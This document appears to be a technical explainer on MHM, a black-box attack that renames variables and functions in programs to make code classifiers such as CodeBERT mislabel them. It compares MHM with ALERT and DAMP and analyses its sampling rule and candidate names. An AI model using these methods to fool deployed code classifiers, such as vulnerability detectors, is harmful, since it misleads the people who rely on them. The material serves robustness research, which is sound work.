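# Metropolis-Hastings identifier renaming as an attack on code classifiers

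## Code classifiers, renaming attacks and Metropolis-Hastings sampling

The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM) is a method for finding programs that a code classifier gets wrong. A code classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts programs into categories, such as the problem each program solves. MHM starts with a program that the classifier labels correctly and renames its variables and functions, one at a time, to look for a version that gets a different label. Renaming doesn't change what the program does, so any change of label is a mistake. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. MHM is named after Metropolis-Hastings sampling, an older statistical algorithm whose rule it uses to accept or reject each new name.

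A few lines of C are enough to show the kind of change involved. This program reads a number and prints the sum of all the integers up to it:

```c
int main() {
    int a, i, sum = 0;
    scanf("%d", &a);
    for (i = 1; i <= a; i++)
        sum += i;
    printf("%d\n", sum);
    return 0;
}
```

Renaming `a` to `argc` in the three places where it occurs doesn't change the program's output, which is still 15 for an input of 5, but a classifier may label the program differently. Although the program above is only an illustration, Zhang and colleagues give `a` to `argc` as an example of a renaming that led a classifier to the wrong category.

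### What the classifier takes in and puts out

A classifier C takes a program x and returns C(x), a list of probabilities, one per category, that sum to one. Some models take the program as a sequence of characters or tokens, others as a tree or a graph. The model predicts the category with the highest probability, so an attack succeeds when another category's probability exceeds C(x)[y], the model's confidence in the correct label y.

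Two tasks recur in the literature on MHM. In functionality classification, the model has to identify which problem a program solves. Zhang and colleagues used C and C++ programs from an online judging site, with 104 categories, one for each programming problem. In authorship attribution, the model has to identify who wrote the code. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which introduced a later renaming attack called ALERT, included authorship attribution as one of its three tasks.

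A model can come to depend on names because they can indicate what a program does. One program in the functionality data contained a variable called `sushu`, romanized Chinese for "prime number". A model trained on many such programs can score well by learning the vocabulary along with the logic. When MHM renamed that variable to `maxindex`, the model's answer changed. Depending on names is less clearly a flaw in authorship attribution, because a programmer's naming habits are fair evidence of who wrote the code, whereas a model can classify what a program does without them.

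The model under attack is the victim model. Four of them come up repeatedly:

- LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a network that takes the program as a sequence of tokens and updates an internal state at each one.
- ASTNN takes the program's abstract syntax tree, the nested structure of statements and expressions that a parser builds. It held the best accuracy on the functionality data when Zhang and colleagues attacked it.
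- CodeBERT is a transformer that its developers pretrained on code together with descriptions in ordinary language. Users then fine-tune it for a particular task.
- GraphCodeBERT is another pretrained model of code, which the ALERT study fine-tuned and attacked alongside CodeBERT.

None of the four is a general-purpose language model of the GPT-4 kind.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered in order to make a model fail. For images the usual requirement is that the alteration be too small to notice. That requirement has no counterpart in code, where a reader can see every change. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for equivalence in place of smallness. Given a program x that the victim model classifies correctly, a second program x̂ is an adversarial example for x if it meets three conditions:

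1. x̂ obeys all the lexical and grammatical rules of the programming language, so that it compiles.
2. On every legal input, x̂ produces the same output as x.
3. The victim model's answer for x̂ differs from the correct label y.

The second condition is hard to check by testing, because nobody can run a program on every legal input. Renaming meets it by construction, since behaviour cannot change if the attacker replaces every occurrence of a name the program defines with a legal identifier that the program does not already use. More complex rewrites, such as reordering statements, require program analysis to show that they are safe.

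The definition doesn't require the new name to make sense. A loop counter called `maxindex` meets all three conditions, even though it would look odd to another programmer. The ALERT paper criticizes this, and its attack looks for names that fit the surrounding code.

Software engineers also call this procedure metamorphic testing. It spares the tester from working out the correct answer for each new test case, because the correct answer for x is also correct for x̂. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that test code models this way, some of them labelled as adversarial attacks and others as counterfactual examples or obfuscation. Variable renaming is a popular transformation in these studies, though some define it much more carefully than others.

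### Why the methods used on images do not carry over

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can use calculus. The gradient of the model's loss (a measure of its error) shows how the error would respond to a slight brightening or darkening of each pixel. The attacker then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that makes things worse. A standard version of the step, the fast gradient sign method, is

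x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)),

where J is the loss and ε is a small constant. This works because a slightly brighter pixel is still a pixel. There is no identifier slightly to one side of `a` in the direction of `argc`.

A network typically stores each name as a row number in a table of vectors. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) explains that the derivative of the loss with respect to a row number is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can differentiate with respect to the vector instead, but the resulting step usually ends between the vectors of real names. The attacker then has to round to a neighbouring name, which may not be a good choice.

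Yefet and colleagues found a better way to use gradients on discrete names. Their attack, DAMP, represents a name as a list of zeros with a 1 in the position belonging to that name. It takes a gradient step on the whole list, picks the name whose entry is now the largest, renames the variable and checks the model's prediction. One Java example targeted code2vec, a model that predicts a suitable name for a method from its body. The model labelled a sorting routine `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. After DAMP renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that discrete code makes gradients hard to use, but an attack can still use them.

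DAMP is a white-box attack because it computes gradients, which requires access to the internals of the victim model or of a similar model that the attacker has trained as a stand-in. MHM is a black-box attack, in which the attacker submits a program and gets back only the label and the probabilities. Each program variant that the victim model evaluates is one query. MHM needs the probabilities to compare the model's confidence before and after each renaming, so it couldn't make this comparison if a service returned only the label.

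A program with five variables and 5,000 available names has about 3 × 10¹⁸ possible renamings, and a black-box attacker has to query the classifier to test each one. That is too many to rely on trying names at random, so the attacker needs a way to use the classifier's earlier outputs to choose which names to try next.

### Metropolis-Hastings sampling

Zhang and colleagues treat this search as a sampling problem. The target is a probability distribution over all renamed versions of a program, with more weight on versions for which the victim model assigns low probability to the correct label. Samples from this distribution tend to be programs that the model misclassifies or comes close to misclassifying. Metropolis-Hastings can draw these samples when direct sampling is infeasible.

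The algorithm needs a target distribution π, but only up to a constant, so it is enough to be able to compute a weight for any given state without the sum that would turn the weights into probabilities. With 10¹⁸ states, that sum is infeasible to compute, while the ratio of two weights is easy. The algorithm also needs a proposal distribution Q(x′|x), the probability of suggesting a move to x′ when the current state is x. Each iteration then runs as follows.

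1. From the current state x, draw a proposal x′ from Q(x′|x).
2. Compute the acceptance ratio α* = π(x′)Q(x|x′) / π(x)Q(x′|x).
3. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1. If u is less than α*, move to x′. Otherwise stay at x.
4. Record the state in which the step ended, and go back to the beginning.

The sampler therefore accepts a proposal with probability min{1, α*}, so it always accepts when the ratio α* is at least 1. The unknown constant in π cancels because π appears only in the ratio π(x′)/π(x).

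A toy model of the weather has two states, dry with weight 3 and wet with weight 1, so the chain should spend 75% of its steps in dry and 25% in wet. The proposal is always the other state. From wet, α* is 3/1, so the chain always moves to dry. From dry, α* is 1/3, so it moves to wet one time in three and otherwise stays put. Dry spells therefore last three steps on average and wet spells last one, which gives the expected 75% and 25%.

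Suppose that one records a state only after an accepted move. The record then alternates between dry and wet, so each makes up half of it, even though dry has the higher probability. A rejected move has to count the current state again because these repeats give dry its larger share. Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953) gave the same reason in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*: leaving out the failed moves would undercount the states from which those moves started.

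MHM breaks this rule. After a rejection, it keeps the current program but adds nothing to its output, which contains only accepted programs that the victim model misclassifies. This would be a serious error when estimating an average, but it doesn't matter to an attacker who wants a single misclassified program.

The toy example leaves out the two Q terms because its proposal is symmetric. The sampler is as likely to propose wet from dry as dry from wet, so the terms cancel. They matter when the proposal is asymmetric. If the sampler is twice as likely to propose x′ from x as x from x′, then Q(x|x′)/Q(x′|x) is one half, which halves the acceptance ratio to compensate.

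If the weather chain never accepted a move to a lighter state, it would reach dry and never leave. In a space with many peaks, a chain that only climbs gets stuck on the nearest one. Robert (2015), in *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, compares the sampler to a museum visitor in a blackout who has to view a painting one patch at a time with a small torch.

If the chain can reach every state, its record will match the target in the long run, but the theory does not give the required run length. Robert ran 10,000 iterations on a target with several peaks. With moderate steps, the sampler rejected about half of its proposals and reproduced the target well. With steps a tenth of that size, the chain took more than 9,000 different values but properly explored only one peak. A high acceptance rate therefore does not show that the chain has explored the whole target. The algorithm is also hard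 to speed up with more computing power because each proposal depends on the outcome of the previous one, which *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) lists as a drawback.

Zhang and colleagues state that MHM eventually converges, but in the same passage they cap the number of iterations to save time. The long-run guarantee doesn't apply to an attack that stops at the cap or at its first success. In practice, MHM uses the accept-or-reject rule from Metropolis-Hastings as a search method that favors improvements but can also accept worse candidates.

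### From physics to program text

Metropolis and colleagues devised the original algorithm at Los Alamos to compute the properties of matter from the behaviour of its particles. They moved one particle at a time, always accepted a move that lowered the energy, and accepted a move that raised it by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Their proposals were symmetric, and Hastings (1970), in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications*, extended the method to proposals of any kind. Hastings also presented it as a general tool for statistics, but by Robert's account most statisticians took little notice until about 1990.

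MHM builds directly on MHA, an attack on text classifiers that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues presented in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* at the 2019 ACL conference on computational linguistics. Huangzhao Zhang is the first author of both papers. MHA replaces, inserts and deletes words in a sentence. The sampler's target is the product of the sentence's probability under a language model, which keeps it fluent, and the probability that the victim model gives to a wrong label. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the black-box version needed an average of 682 calls to the victim model, against 972 for a rival attack based on a genetic algorithm.

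Nothing in MHA's target distribution preserves meaning, so its edits can change the correct answer. In one published example, the first sentence has a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second says that a male has a device near his mouth. MHA changed the second to "a man has a device near his car", and the victim model changed its answer from "entailment" to "neutral". Neutral is correct for the new sentence, so the model had made no mistake. With code, the attacker can rule this out by restricting the moves to renamings. MHM does this and also drops the language model, so only the victim model's confidence guides the search.

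## One iteration of the attack: proposing a name and deciding whether to keep it

MHM needs a victim model C, a program x that the model classifies correctly as y, and three settings: a cap m on the number of iterations, the number n of adversarial examples to look for, and the number c of candidate names to consider at each step. Zhang and colleagues set out the procedure in 25 lines of pseudocode, which they call Algorithm 1. The first three lines make x the current program, create n empty slots for the output and gather every identifier in the vocabulary into one list. The rest is a loop, and each pass through it is one iteration:

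1. Collect the names of all the variables and functions that the program defines (line 5). This set is S.
2. Draw one name s from S, with equal probability for each (line 6).
3. Take c names from the vocabulary that are not in S (line 7). This set is T.
4. Draw one name t from T, again with equal probability (line 8).
5. Replace every occurrence of s in the current program with t, which gives the proposal x′ (line 9).
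6. Query the victim model on x′ and compute the acceptance ratio α* (line 10).
7. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 (line 11).
8. If u is less than α*, make x′ the current program. If the model also mislabels x′, add it to the output (lines 12 to 18).
9. Otherwise keep the current program and add nothing to the output (lines 19 to 21).

In the short C program that sums the integers up to its input, S contains `a`, `i` and `sum`. It excludes `scanf` and `printf` because the program doesn't define them. It must also exclude `main`, because a C program starts there, although the pseudocode makes no exception for it. Suppose MHM draws `a` and the new name `argc`, and the renaming lowers the model's confidence from 0.97 to 0.91. Then α* is 0.09/0.03 = 3, and MHM keeps the new name whatever u is. The next iteration might rename `sum` to `len` and raise the confidence to 0.94. Then α* is 0.06/0.09,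 or about 0.67, so MHM would keep `len` if u were 0.41 and drop it if u were 0.80.

MHM proposes names without considering their meaning. A loop counter is as likely to be picked as a revealing name like `sushu`, and replacements that resemble the original, such as `cnt` for `count`, are not favored. MHA, an earlier attack on text classifiers by Zhang and colleagues, works through the words of a sentence in order and uses a language model to pick 30 possible replacements. It then scores all 30 with the victim model before drawing one, so a single proposal can require many queries. MHM draws a name without scoring candidates first, so it needs only one query per iteration, as long as it stores the confidence of the current program.

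*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* describes MHM as an attack that renames local variables, but the set S in Algorithm 1 also includes function names.

### The target distribution

The acceptance ratio comes from a target distribution over renamed versions of the program. Zhang and colleagues define it as

π(x) ∝ (1 − C(x)[y]) · X₁(x) · X₂(x) ⋯ X_k(x),

where each X is 1 if the program obeys one of the language's rules and 0 if it breaks it. A program that doesn't compile therefore has zero weight. Since a careful renaming never breaks a rule, the X terms are always 1 and drop out, which leaves 1 − C(x)[y]. On the functionality data, this is the total probability that the model assigns to the 103 wrong categories.

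A misclassified program always has a weight above 0.5, because some other category has a higher probability than y and the two cannot add up to more than 1. A program that the model labels correctly with 0.99 confidence has a weight of 0.01, so any misclassified version outweighs it by at least 50 to 1. The ratio between two misclassified versions is never more than 2 to 1, so the target hardly distinguishes a narrow mistake from a gross one.

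A high weight doesn't guarantee a mistake. If the correct category has a probability of 0.30 and each of the other 103 has less than 0.01, the weight is 0.70 and the label is still right. So Algorithm 1 has to check the label separately, in line 15.

### Deriving the acceptance ratio

In the general Metropolis-Hastings ratio, π(x′)Q(x|x′) / π(x)Q(x′|x), the Q terms depend on how MHM draws its names. To get from x to x′, it has to draw s from S(x) and then t from T(x). Both draws are uniform, so Q(x′|x) is 1/|S(x)| times 1/|T(x)|, where the bars denote the number of names in a set. To get back, it has to draw t from S(x′) and s from T(x′). Substituting these gives

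α* = (1 − C(x′)[y]) / (1 − C(x)[y]) × |S(x)||T(x)| / |S(x′)||T(x′)|.

Renaming swaps one name for another, so S(x) and S(x′) are the same size and cancel exactly. For the T terms, Zhang and colleagues make an approximation: they assume that the candidate set after the renaming is the same as the one before. Then the whole second factor is 1, and

α* = (1 − C(x′)[y]) / (1 − C(x)[y]).

Taken literally, the assumption is false, because t is in T(x) but cannot be in T(x′), where it is already in use. The cancellation requires only that s be as likely to be drawn in the return move as t was in the forward move. This holds if MHM picks its c candidates at random from a vocabulary that includes s, but fails if s is the programmer's original name and is missing from the vocabulary. The return move then has probability zero, so the exact α* is also zero and a true Metropolis-Hastings sampler would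 never make the change. MHM makes it anyway and can never restore the original name, which invalidates the sampling theory for that name but does not hinder an attacker.

### How selective the rule is

The ratio depends on the relative change in 1 − C, so the same change in confidence affects it more when C is closer to 1.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | α* | Chance of keeping the new name |
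|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.875 | 87.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 93% |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 7% |

When the confidence is 0.98, a rise of one percentage point halves the weight, and MHM rejects half of such proposals. At 0.60, a rise of five points reduces the weight by only an eighth. The rule is therefore selective while confidence is high and close to a random walk near the decision boundary, where it is likely to accept small changes in either direction. There, it often rejects only large rises in confidence, as in the last row.

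MHM's published rule always accepts a name that lowers the classifier's confidence, and it accepts many that raise it. The review by Asgari and colleagues incorrectly describes the probability of acceptance as proportional to the decrease in confidence. If it were, MHM would be ten times as likely to accept a drop from 0.60 to 0.50 as a drop from 0.99 to 0.98, and would never accept a rise.

Algorithm 1 checks the label only after it accepts a proposal, so MHM can also reject a successful adversarial example. Suppose the correct category leads with a probability of 0.30, and a renaming raises it to 0.35 while another category rises to 0.40. The classifier now mislabels the program, but the acceptance probability α* is 0.93, so MHM rejects the renaming 7% of the time.

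### A chain with four names

The example below has one variable and four possible names, so it can be worked out in full. The names and confidences are invented. At each iteration, MHM proposes one of the three names not in use, each with probability 1/3.

| Name | Confidence | Weight 1 − C | Long-run share | Average stay, in iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `prime` | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.7% | 1 |
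| `flag` | 0.90 | 0.10 | 7.4% | 1.2 |
| `k` | 0.70 | 0.30 | 22.2% | 2 |
| `argc` | 0.10 | 0.90 | 66.7% | 6 |

Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.35, gives the share of iterations the chain spends on each name in the long run. From `prime`, every proposal is an improvement, so the chain leaves on the next iteration. From `argc`, it accepts a move to `k` with probability 0.30/0.90 = 1/3, to `flag` with probability 1/9 and to `prime` with probability 1/18. These probabilities sum to 1/2, and each name is proposed with probability 1/3, so the chain has a 1/6 chance of leaving `argc` per iteration and stays there for six iterations on average.

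The shares stay constant because the chain moves between any two names equally often in each direction. It spends 22.2% of its time at `k` and moves from there to `argc` with probability 1/3, so this move occurs in 7.4% of all iterations. It spends 66.7% of its time at `argc` and moves to `k` with probability 1/3 × 1/3, so the reverse move also occurs in 7.4% of iterations. Such a chain is called reversible, and *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* proves that the Metropolis-Hastings ratio produces this balance for any target.

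This chain also settles quickly. If it starts at `prime`, the probability that it is at `argc` is 33% after one iteration, 50% after two and 58% after three. After ten it is 66.6%, almost exactly the long-run value.

### Two lines that do not match the derivation

Line 10 of Algorithm 1 divides by 1 − C(x)[y], where x is the original program. The derivation requires the current program, written x_{t−1} in the pseudocode. The two programs are the same until the first change is accepted.

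Implementing line 10 as printed would produce a different algorithm. If the original program has a confidence of 0.99 and the attack has lowered it to 0.30, a proposal that raises it to 0.95 has α* = 0.05/0.70 = 0.07 under the derivation, so MHM would reject it about 93% of the time. As printed, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5, and MHM would always accept it. The printed rule gives equal weight to every version whose confidence is no higher than the original's. If the four-name chain started at `prime`, it would accept every proposal and spend 25% of its time at each name, so `argc` would lose its advantage. *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems* (2026) states that as the acceptance rate approaches one, the chain turns into the process that the proposals alone would generate, which here is random renaming.

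Line 5 has a similar problem, since it collects the names defined in x instead of those in the current program. After `a` becomes `argc`, S would still contain `a` but not `argc`. Renaming `a` again would change nothing, and because `argc` is missing from S, a later iteration could give the same name to `i`. The declaration would then read `int argc, argc, sum = 0;`, which doesn't compile.

Both are probably slips of notation. Line 13 describes the accepted move as a transition from x_{t−1} to x′, and the equations for the proposal treat x as the current program throughout. A reported acceptance rate would help settle the question for line 10, because the printed rule would accept nearly every proposal when the confidence started at 0.99. Zhang and colleagues reported acceptance rates between 9.7% and 34.4% for MHA, but none for MHM.

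### Whether MHM is a sampler

With both lines corrected, the sequence of current programs is close to a standard Metropolis-Hastings chain, since line 21 carries the current program forward after a rejection. The output differs from such a chain because MHM records only accepted programs.

*Jump Markov Chains and Rejection-Free Metropolis Algorithms* (Rosenthal, Dote and colleagues, 2019) shows that, in the long run, a state's share of such a record is proportional to its target probability times the probability of leaving it. For the four names, the shares are 11.5%, 19.2%, 34.6% and 34.6%. `argc` has three times the weight of `k` but appears equally often, because each of the chain's long stays at `argc` counts only once. *A vanilla Rao–Blackwellization of Metropolis–Hastings algorithms* (Douc and Robert, 2009) uses the same result and shows how to correct for it by weighting each accepted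 state by the number of iterations the chain spent there. MHM could keep that count without any extra queries.

The label check narrows the output further. If `argc` is the only one of the four names that causes a mistake, the chain spends about 667 of 1,000 iterations at `argc` and enters it about 111 times. Algorithm 1 does not check for duplicates, so the output would contain about 111 copies of one program. An attacker who asks for several adversarial examples may receive the same one more than once, though this is less likely with many variables and thousands of names.

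Zhang and colleagues also argue that MHM converges because renaming is invertible, which they say makes the chain aperiodic and ergodic. Invertibility alone is not enough. A chain with two equally weighted names that always proposes the other one will alternate forever, and its probabilities will never settle, even though every move is invertible. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) gives the usual conditions. The chain must be irreducible, which means that it can reach every part of the space that has positive probability, and aperiodic, which follows if it has some chance of repeating a state. MHM is irreducible over the names in its vocabulary, and it is generally aperiodic because it sometimes rejects a proposal. The conclusion therefore holds, except for original names that the chain cannot restore.

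The cap on iterations matters more. MHA stopped after 200 proposals. On a program with five variables and 5,000 names, it would visit at most 200 new versions out of about 3 × 10¹⁸. Robert notes that the first values of a chain depend heavily on where it started, so statisticians usually discard them. MHM has no such warm-up period and keeps any mistake it finds early. Its output is a set of mistakes found within a few renamings of the original, so it can't reliably estimate what fraction of all possible renamings would fool the model.

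### MHM as a randomized search

A search for a single misclassified program must be able to reach one, preferably quickly. It does not have to visit programs in the correct long-run proportions, and the proposal terms in the acceptance ratio do not have to cancel exactly.

MHM still has a weak guarantee of success. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that any irreducible chain on a finite set of states eventually finds the best one, so with no cap on its running time, MHM would find a misclassified version if its vocabulary allowed one. They add that the time could be extremely long, and in one of their examples, a chain with a faulty acceptance rule needs a time that grows exponentially with the size of the space. Renaming at random, with no acceptance rule, has the same guarantee, so MHM's rule is justified only if it makes the search faster.

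With a single variable, the acceptance rule does not make the attack faster. In the four-name chain, each iteration proposes `argc` with probability 1/3 whatever the current name is, so any rule that accepts `argc` first reaches it after three iterations on average. The rule can help only when an attack needs several renamings, because it then affects whether a useful name is still in place when the next one is proposed.

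Suppose a program has two variables, each with its own list of 101 names, and exactly one name on each list is a trigger. The model misclassifies the program only when both variables have their trigger names. The search starts with neither and, as in MHM, picks a variable at random and proposes one of its 100 other names. In the first case, the model's confidence in the correct class is 0.99 with no triggers, 0.90 with one and 0.30 with both. In the second, it is 0.90 with no triggers, 0.95 with one and 0.10 with both.

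| Acceptance rule | Average iterations when one trigger lowers confidence | Average iterations when one trigger raises confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every proposal | 10,300 | 10,300 |
| MHM's rule | 1,300 | 20,400 |
| Accept unless confidence rises | 300 | never succeeds |

In the first case, a search that accepts every proposal usually loses the first trigger before it finds the second. MHM rejects nine out of ten proposals that would remove the first trigger, which makes the search about eight times as fast. A greedy search, which never accepts a rise in confidence, is even faster. Line 10 as printed would give no advantage here, because the original program has the lowest weight of any version. The search would accept every proposal and need 10,300 iterations.

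In the second case, the greedy search gets stuck at the start because it would first have to accept a version with a higher confidence. MHM can get past this point, but it takes 20,400 iterations on average, twice as many as random renaming and far more than a cap of a few hundred would allow. Accepting worse names therefore keeps MHM from getting stuck forever, but it may help little in a short run.

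How often real programs resemble either case has to be measured. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) reports that many attacks succeed after replacing only one identifier. For those programs the acceptance rule can contribute little, since the search ends once the right name comes up. The same study found that MHM had a higher success rate than a simpler attack, WIR-Random, in every comparison. That doesn't isolate the effect of the acceptance rule, because success also depends on how an attack chooses substitutes, which the study treats as a separate factor. A direct test would keep MHM's proposals and number of queries fixed and change only the rule, as in the table above. Zhang and colleagues did not run one, and compared MHM only with a genetic algorithm designed for ordinary language.

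Later attacks differ in how much they rely on randomness. In *Fraud's Bargain Attacks to Textual Classifiers via Metropolis-Hasting Sampling (Student Abstract)*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2023) argue that attacks on text often fail because they follow deterministic rules, and they use Metropolis-Hastings to choose among randomly generated edits. Strike, a code attack from *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026), renames identifiers with a greedy search that allows a limited number of non-improving moves. This lets it escape some of the dead ends that stop a purely greedy search, without a target distribution or an acceptance ratio.

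Someone who treats MHM as a search can change the rule in similar ways. Checking the label before the acceptance step would save the successes that Algorithm 1 sometimes discards. Raising α* to a power would make the rule stricter near the decision boundary. With a power of five, for example, the chance of accepting a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 falls from 87.5% to 51%. Using a power would change the chain's long-run distribution, but a search that stops after a few hundred iterations never gets close to it.

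## Building the list of candidate names

MHM can only find a mistake if its list of candidate names contains a name that causes one. To build the list, an attacker has to decide which identifiers to rename, where to get the new names and which names to discard. Published versions of MHM differ on all three, so two studies may report MHM results that depend on very different lists.

### Which identifiers to rename

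Zhang and colleagues let MHM rename every variable and function that a program defines. ALERT renames only local variables (those that exist inside a single function), including the function's parameters. It skips any variable that shares its name with a field, a named component of a data structure.

The two rules suit different data. Zhang and colleagues attacked classifiers of whole programs, where a function and all the calls to it are in one file, so the attack can rename them together. One of ALERT's three tasks is to predict whether code contains a security vulnerability. The data for that task is 27,318 single functions from two C projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. The calls to those functions are elsewhere in the projects and would break if an attack renamed the functions.

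The narrower rule gives the attacker fewer names to change. A function name like `isPrime` is a strong clue to what a program does, but ALERT can't rename it. If a snippet has no local variables, ALERT has nothing to rename, and *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* excludes such snippets from its success rates.

### Where the new names come from

Algorithm 1 takes its names from what Zhang and colleagues call the overall vocabulary, presumably that of the victim model. The LSTM's vocabulary had 5,000 entries and the ASTNN's had 8,878. Some entries must be keywords or punctuation, so fewer can be used as names.

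The classifier's vocabulary is a sensible source of candidate names. Models of this kind typically store one entry per whole name and treat every name outside the vocabulary as the same "unknown" entry, so adding a thousand unfamiliar names to the list would in effect add only one candidate.

CodeBERT's vocabulary consists largely of word fragments, so it can't serve as a list of names. DrLC's (2020) *CodeBERT-Attack / oj-attack / main_attack.py*, which runs MHM against CodeBERT on functionality data, instead collects every identifier in the training programs apart from some special names. It keeps each name once, so a name that appears in a single program is as likely to come up as a common one like `i`.

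DrLC's code uses 10 candidates per iteration by default, while the ALERT study gives 30 as the recommended number. In Algorithm 1 the number makes no difference as long as MHM picks the candidates at random, because randomly picking 10 names and then one of those 10 is the same as randomly picking one name from the whole list. The number matters only if an implementation queries the victim model on several candidates before choosing one.

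MHM's search is black-box, but building the list from either of these sources also requires the victim model's vocabulary or training data. An attacker who has neither could collect names from public code. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023) introduced an attack called RNNS that does this. RNNS represents names as vectors to guide its choice of replacements, and it requires each new name to be similar to the old one and close to it in length. It generates these candidates without querying the victim model.

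### Filtering the list

Zhang and colleagues require a new name to start with a letter or an underscore, continue with letters, digits or underscores, and differ from every name the program already defines. The spelling rule alone would allow keywords such as `for`, so an implementation has to exclude those separately.

The other filter also has a gap. A C program that calls `printf` does not define it, so `printf` passes. If MHM then renamed `sum` to `printf` in the short program that adds up integers, the last line would call an integer as a function, and the program would not compile. ALERT avoids this by accepting only names that do not occur anywhere in the code.

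DrLC (2020), in *CodeBERT-Attack / oj-attack / assert_test.py*, tests a filter for candidate names with names it should reject, including `123`, `1_wrong_id`, `for`, `main`, `NULL` and the name of another variable in the same program. The Java version of the test uses `null` instead of `NULL`.

### How ALERT generates names

ALERT builds a separate list for each variable. It uses the pretrained model from which the victim model was made, either CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, and works in three steps:

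1. Split the variable's name into subtokens, the fragments that the pretrained model takes as input. For example, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`.
2. For each subtoken, ask the pretrained model which other subtokens would fit in that position, given the surrounding code. This is masked language prediction, the fill-in-the-blank task on which both models trained. ALERT keeps the highest-ranked answers.
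3. Put the new subtokens into the code and compute a vector for each one in its context. Join these vectors end to end, do the same for the original name, and compare the two results. Keep the most similar candidates and turn them back into names.

The comparison in step 3 uses cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v, this is

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

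In the published experiments, ALERT generated 60 candidates for each occurrence of a variable and kept the 30 most similar. It then merged the lists for all occurrences and removed duplicates, keywords and illegal names. A variable that appears four times could therefore have up to 120 candidates, although the four lists are likely to overlap.

Step 2 favors names that fit the code and step 3 those that resemble the old name, but neither ensures that the new name means the same thing. Programmers use `min` and `max` in similar places, so a model may well give them similar vectors, but swapping one for the other would mislead a human reader too. ALERT also assembles names from fragments without checking that the result is a word or a familiar abbreviation.

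The generator makes no queries to the victim model, but the attacker has to know or guess which pretrained model the victim came from.

The ALERT study also tested a restricted version of MHM, called MHM-NS, which runs MHM's search on ALERT's candidate names. The success rates in that study, from 3.42% to 55.17%, are for MHM-NS, even where the paper calls it MHM. The study used MHM's original list only when people judged the names.

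The shorter list makes the search much smaller. If a program has five variables, and each can keep its old name or take one of 30 candidates, there are 31⁵ possible renamings, or about 29 million, instead of 3 × 10¹⁸. Only 150 of these rename a single variable, so an attacker could try all 150 before trying combinations.

Short lists are still common. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention*, limited ALERT, RNNS and WIR-Random to 30 candidate names each. They point out that a larger search space could produce stronger adversarial examples but would take far more resources.

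### Why some names mislead a classifier

Zhang and colleagues suggest that `maxindex` misled the classifier because it was associated with a different category. If so, replacing `sushu` ("prime number") with it removed evidence for the right category and added evidence for a wrong one.

A list taken from the whole vocabulary has plenty of names of this kind, because it includes names from all 104 programming problems. ALERT's list should have fewer, since it favors names similar to the original. But one example isn't enough to tell how much each effect contributes. An experimenter could separate them by also renaming `sushu` to something uninformative, such as `v1`. If the classifier still made a mistake, removing the old name would have been enough to cause it.

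*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* warns that a very long name may change the output of CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT because the model splits it into many subtokens. An LSTM that reads whole names gives each name one position, regardless of length.

Long names can also push code out of the model's input. The ALERT study set the maximum input to 512 tokens. Suppose a program takes up 450 tokens and uses a one-token variable 20 times. Replacing that variable with a seven-token name adds 120 tokens, for a total of 570, so the model never receives the last 58. If the model then gives the wrong label, the missing code may be the cause. ALERT largely avoids this problem because it replaces subtokens one for one.

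The ALERT study illustrates the difference between the lists with a short function from the vulnerability data:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

A classifier based on CodeBERT labelled this function correctly. MHM fooled it by renaming the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, and ALERT fooled it by renaming the variable to `queue`. MHM's name for the variable probably comes from elsewhere in QEMU, which has a control protocol called QMP. That name is long and unrelated to buffers, and either property could have caused the mistake. The success of `queue` is more informative about the classifier, because a programmer could plausibly have chosen that name.

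### Whether the names look natural

Four programmers, none of them an author, judged the new names in the same study. Each had a degree in computer science and at least four years of programming experience. The researchers found 196 C functions of up to 200 tokens on which MHM, MHM-NS and ALERT had all succeeded and had renamed at least one variable in common. They selected 100 of these at random.

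Participants compared each original function with an altered version in which the changed names were highlighted. They did not know which attack had produced the altered version. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning".

ALERT's names scored 3.95 on average, and those of MHM-NS scored slightly lower. The paper gives the average for the original MHM as 2.18 in its introduction and 1.86 in its results, without explaining the difference. The number of ratings is also unclear, because three attacks on 100 functions make 300 pairs, but the paper states that each participant evaluated 100.

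MHM scores about 1.8 or 2.1 points below ALERT, depending on the figure. Most of that gap must come from the list of candidate names, because MHM-NS uses the same search as MHM and scores almost as well as ALERT.

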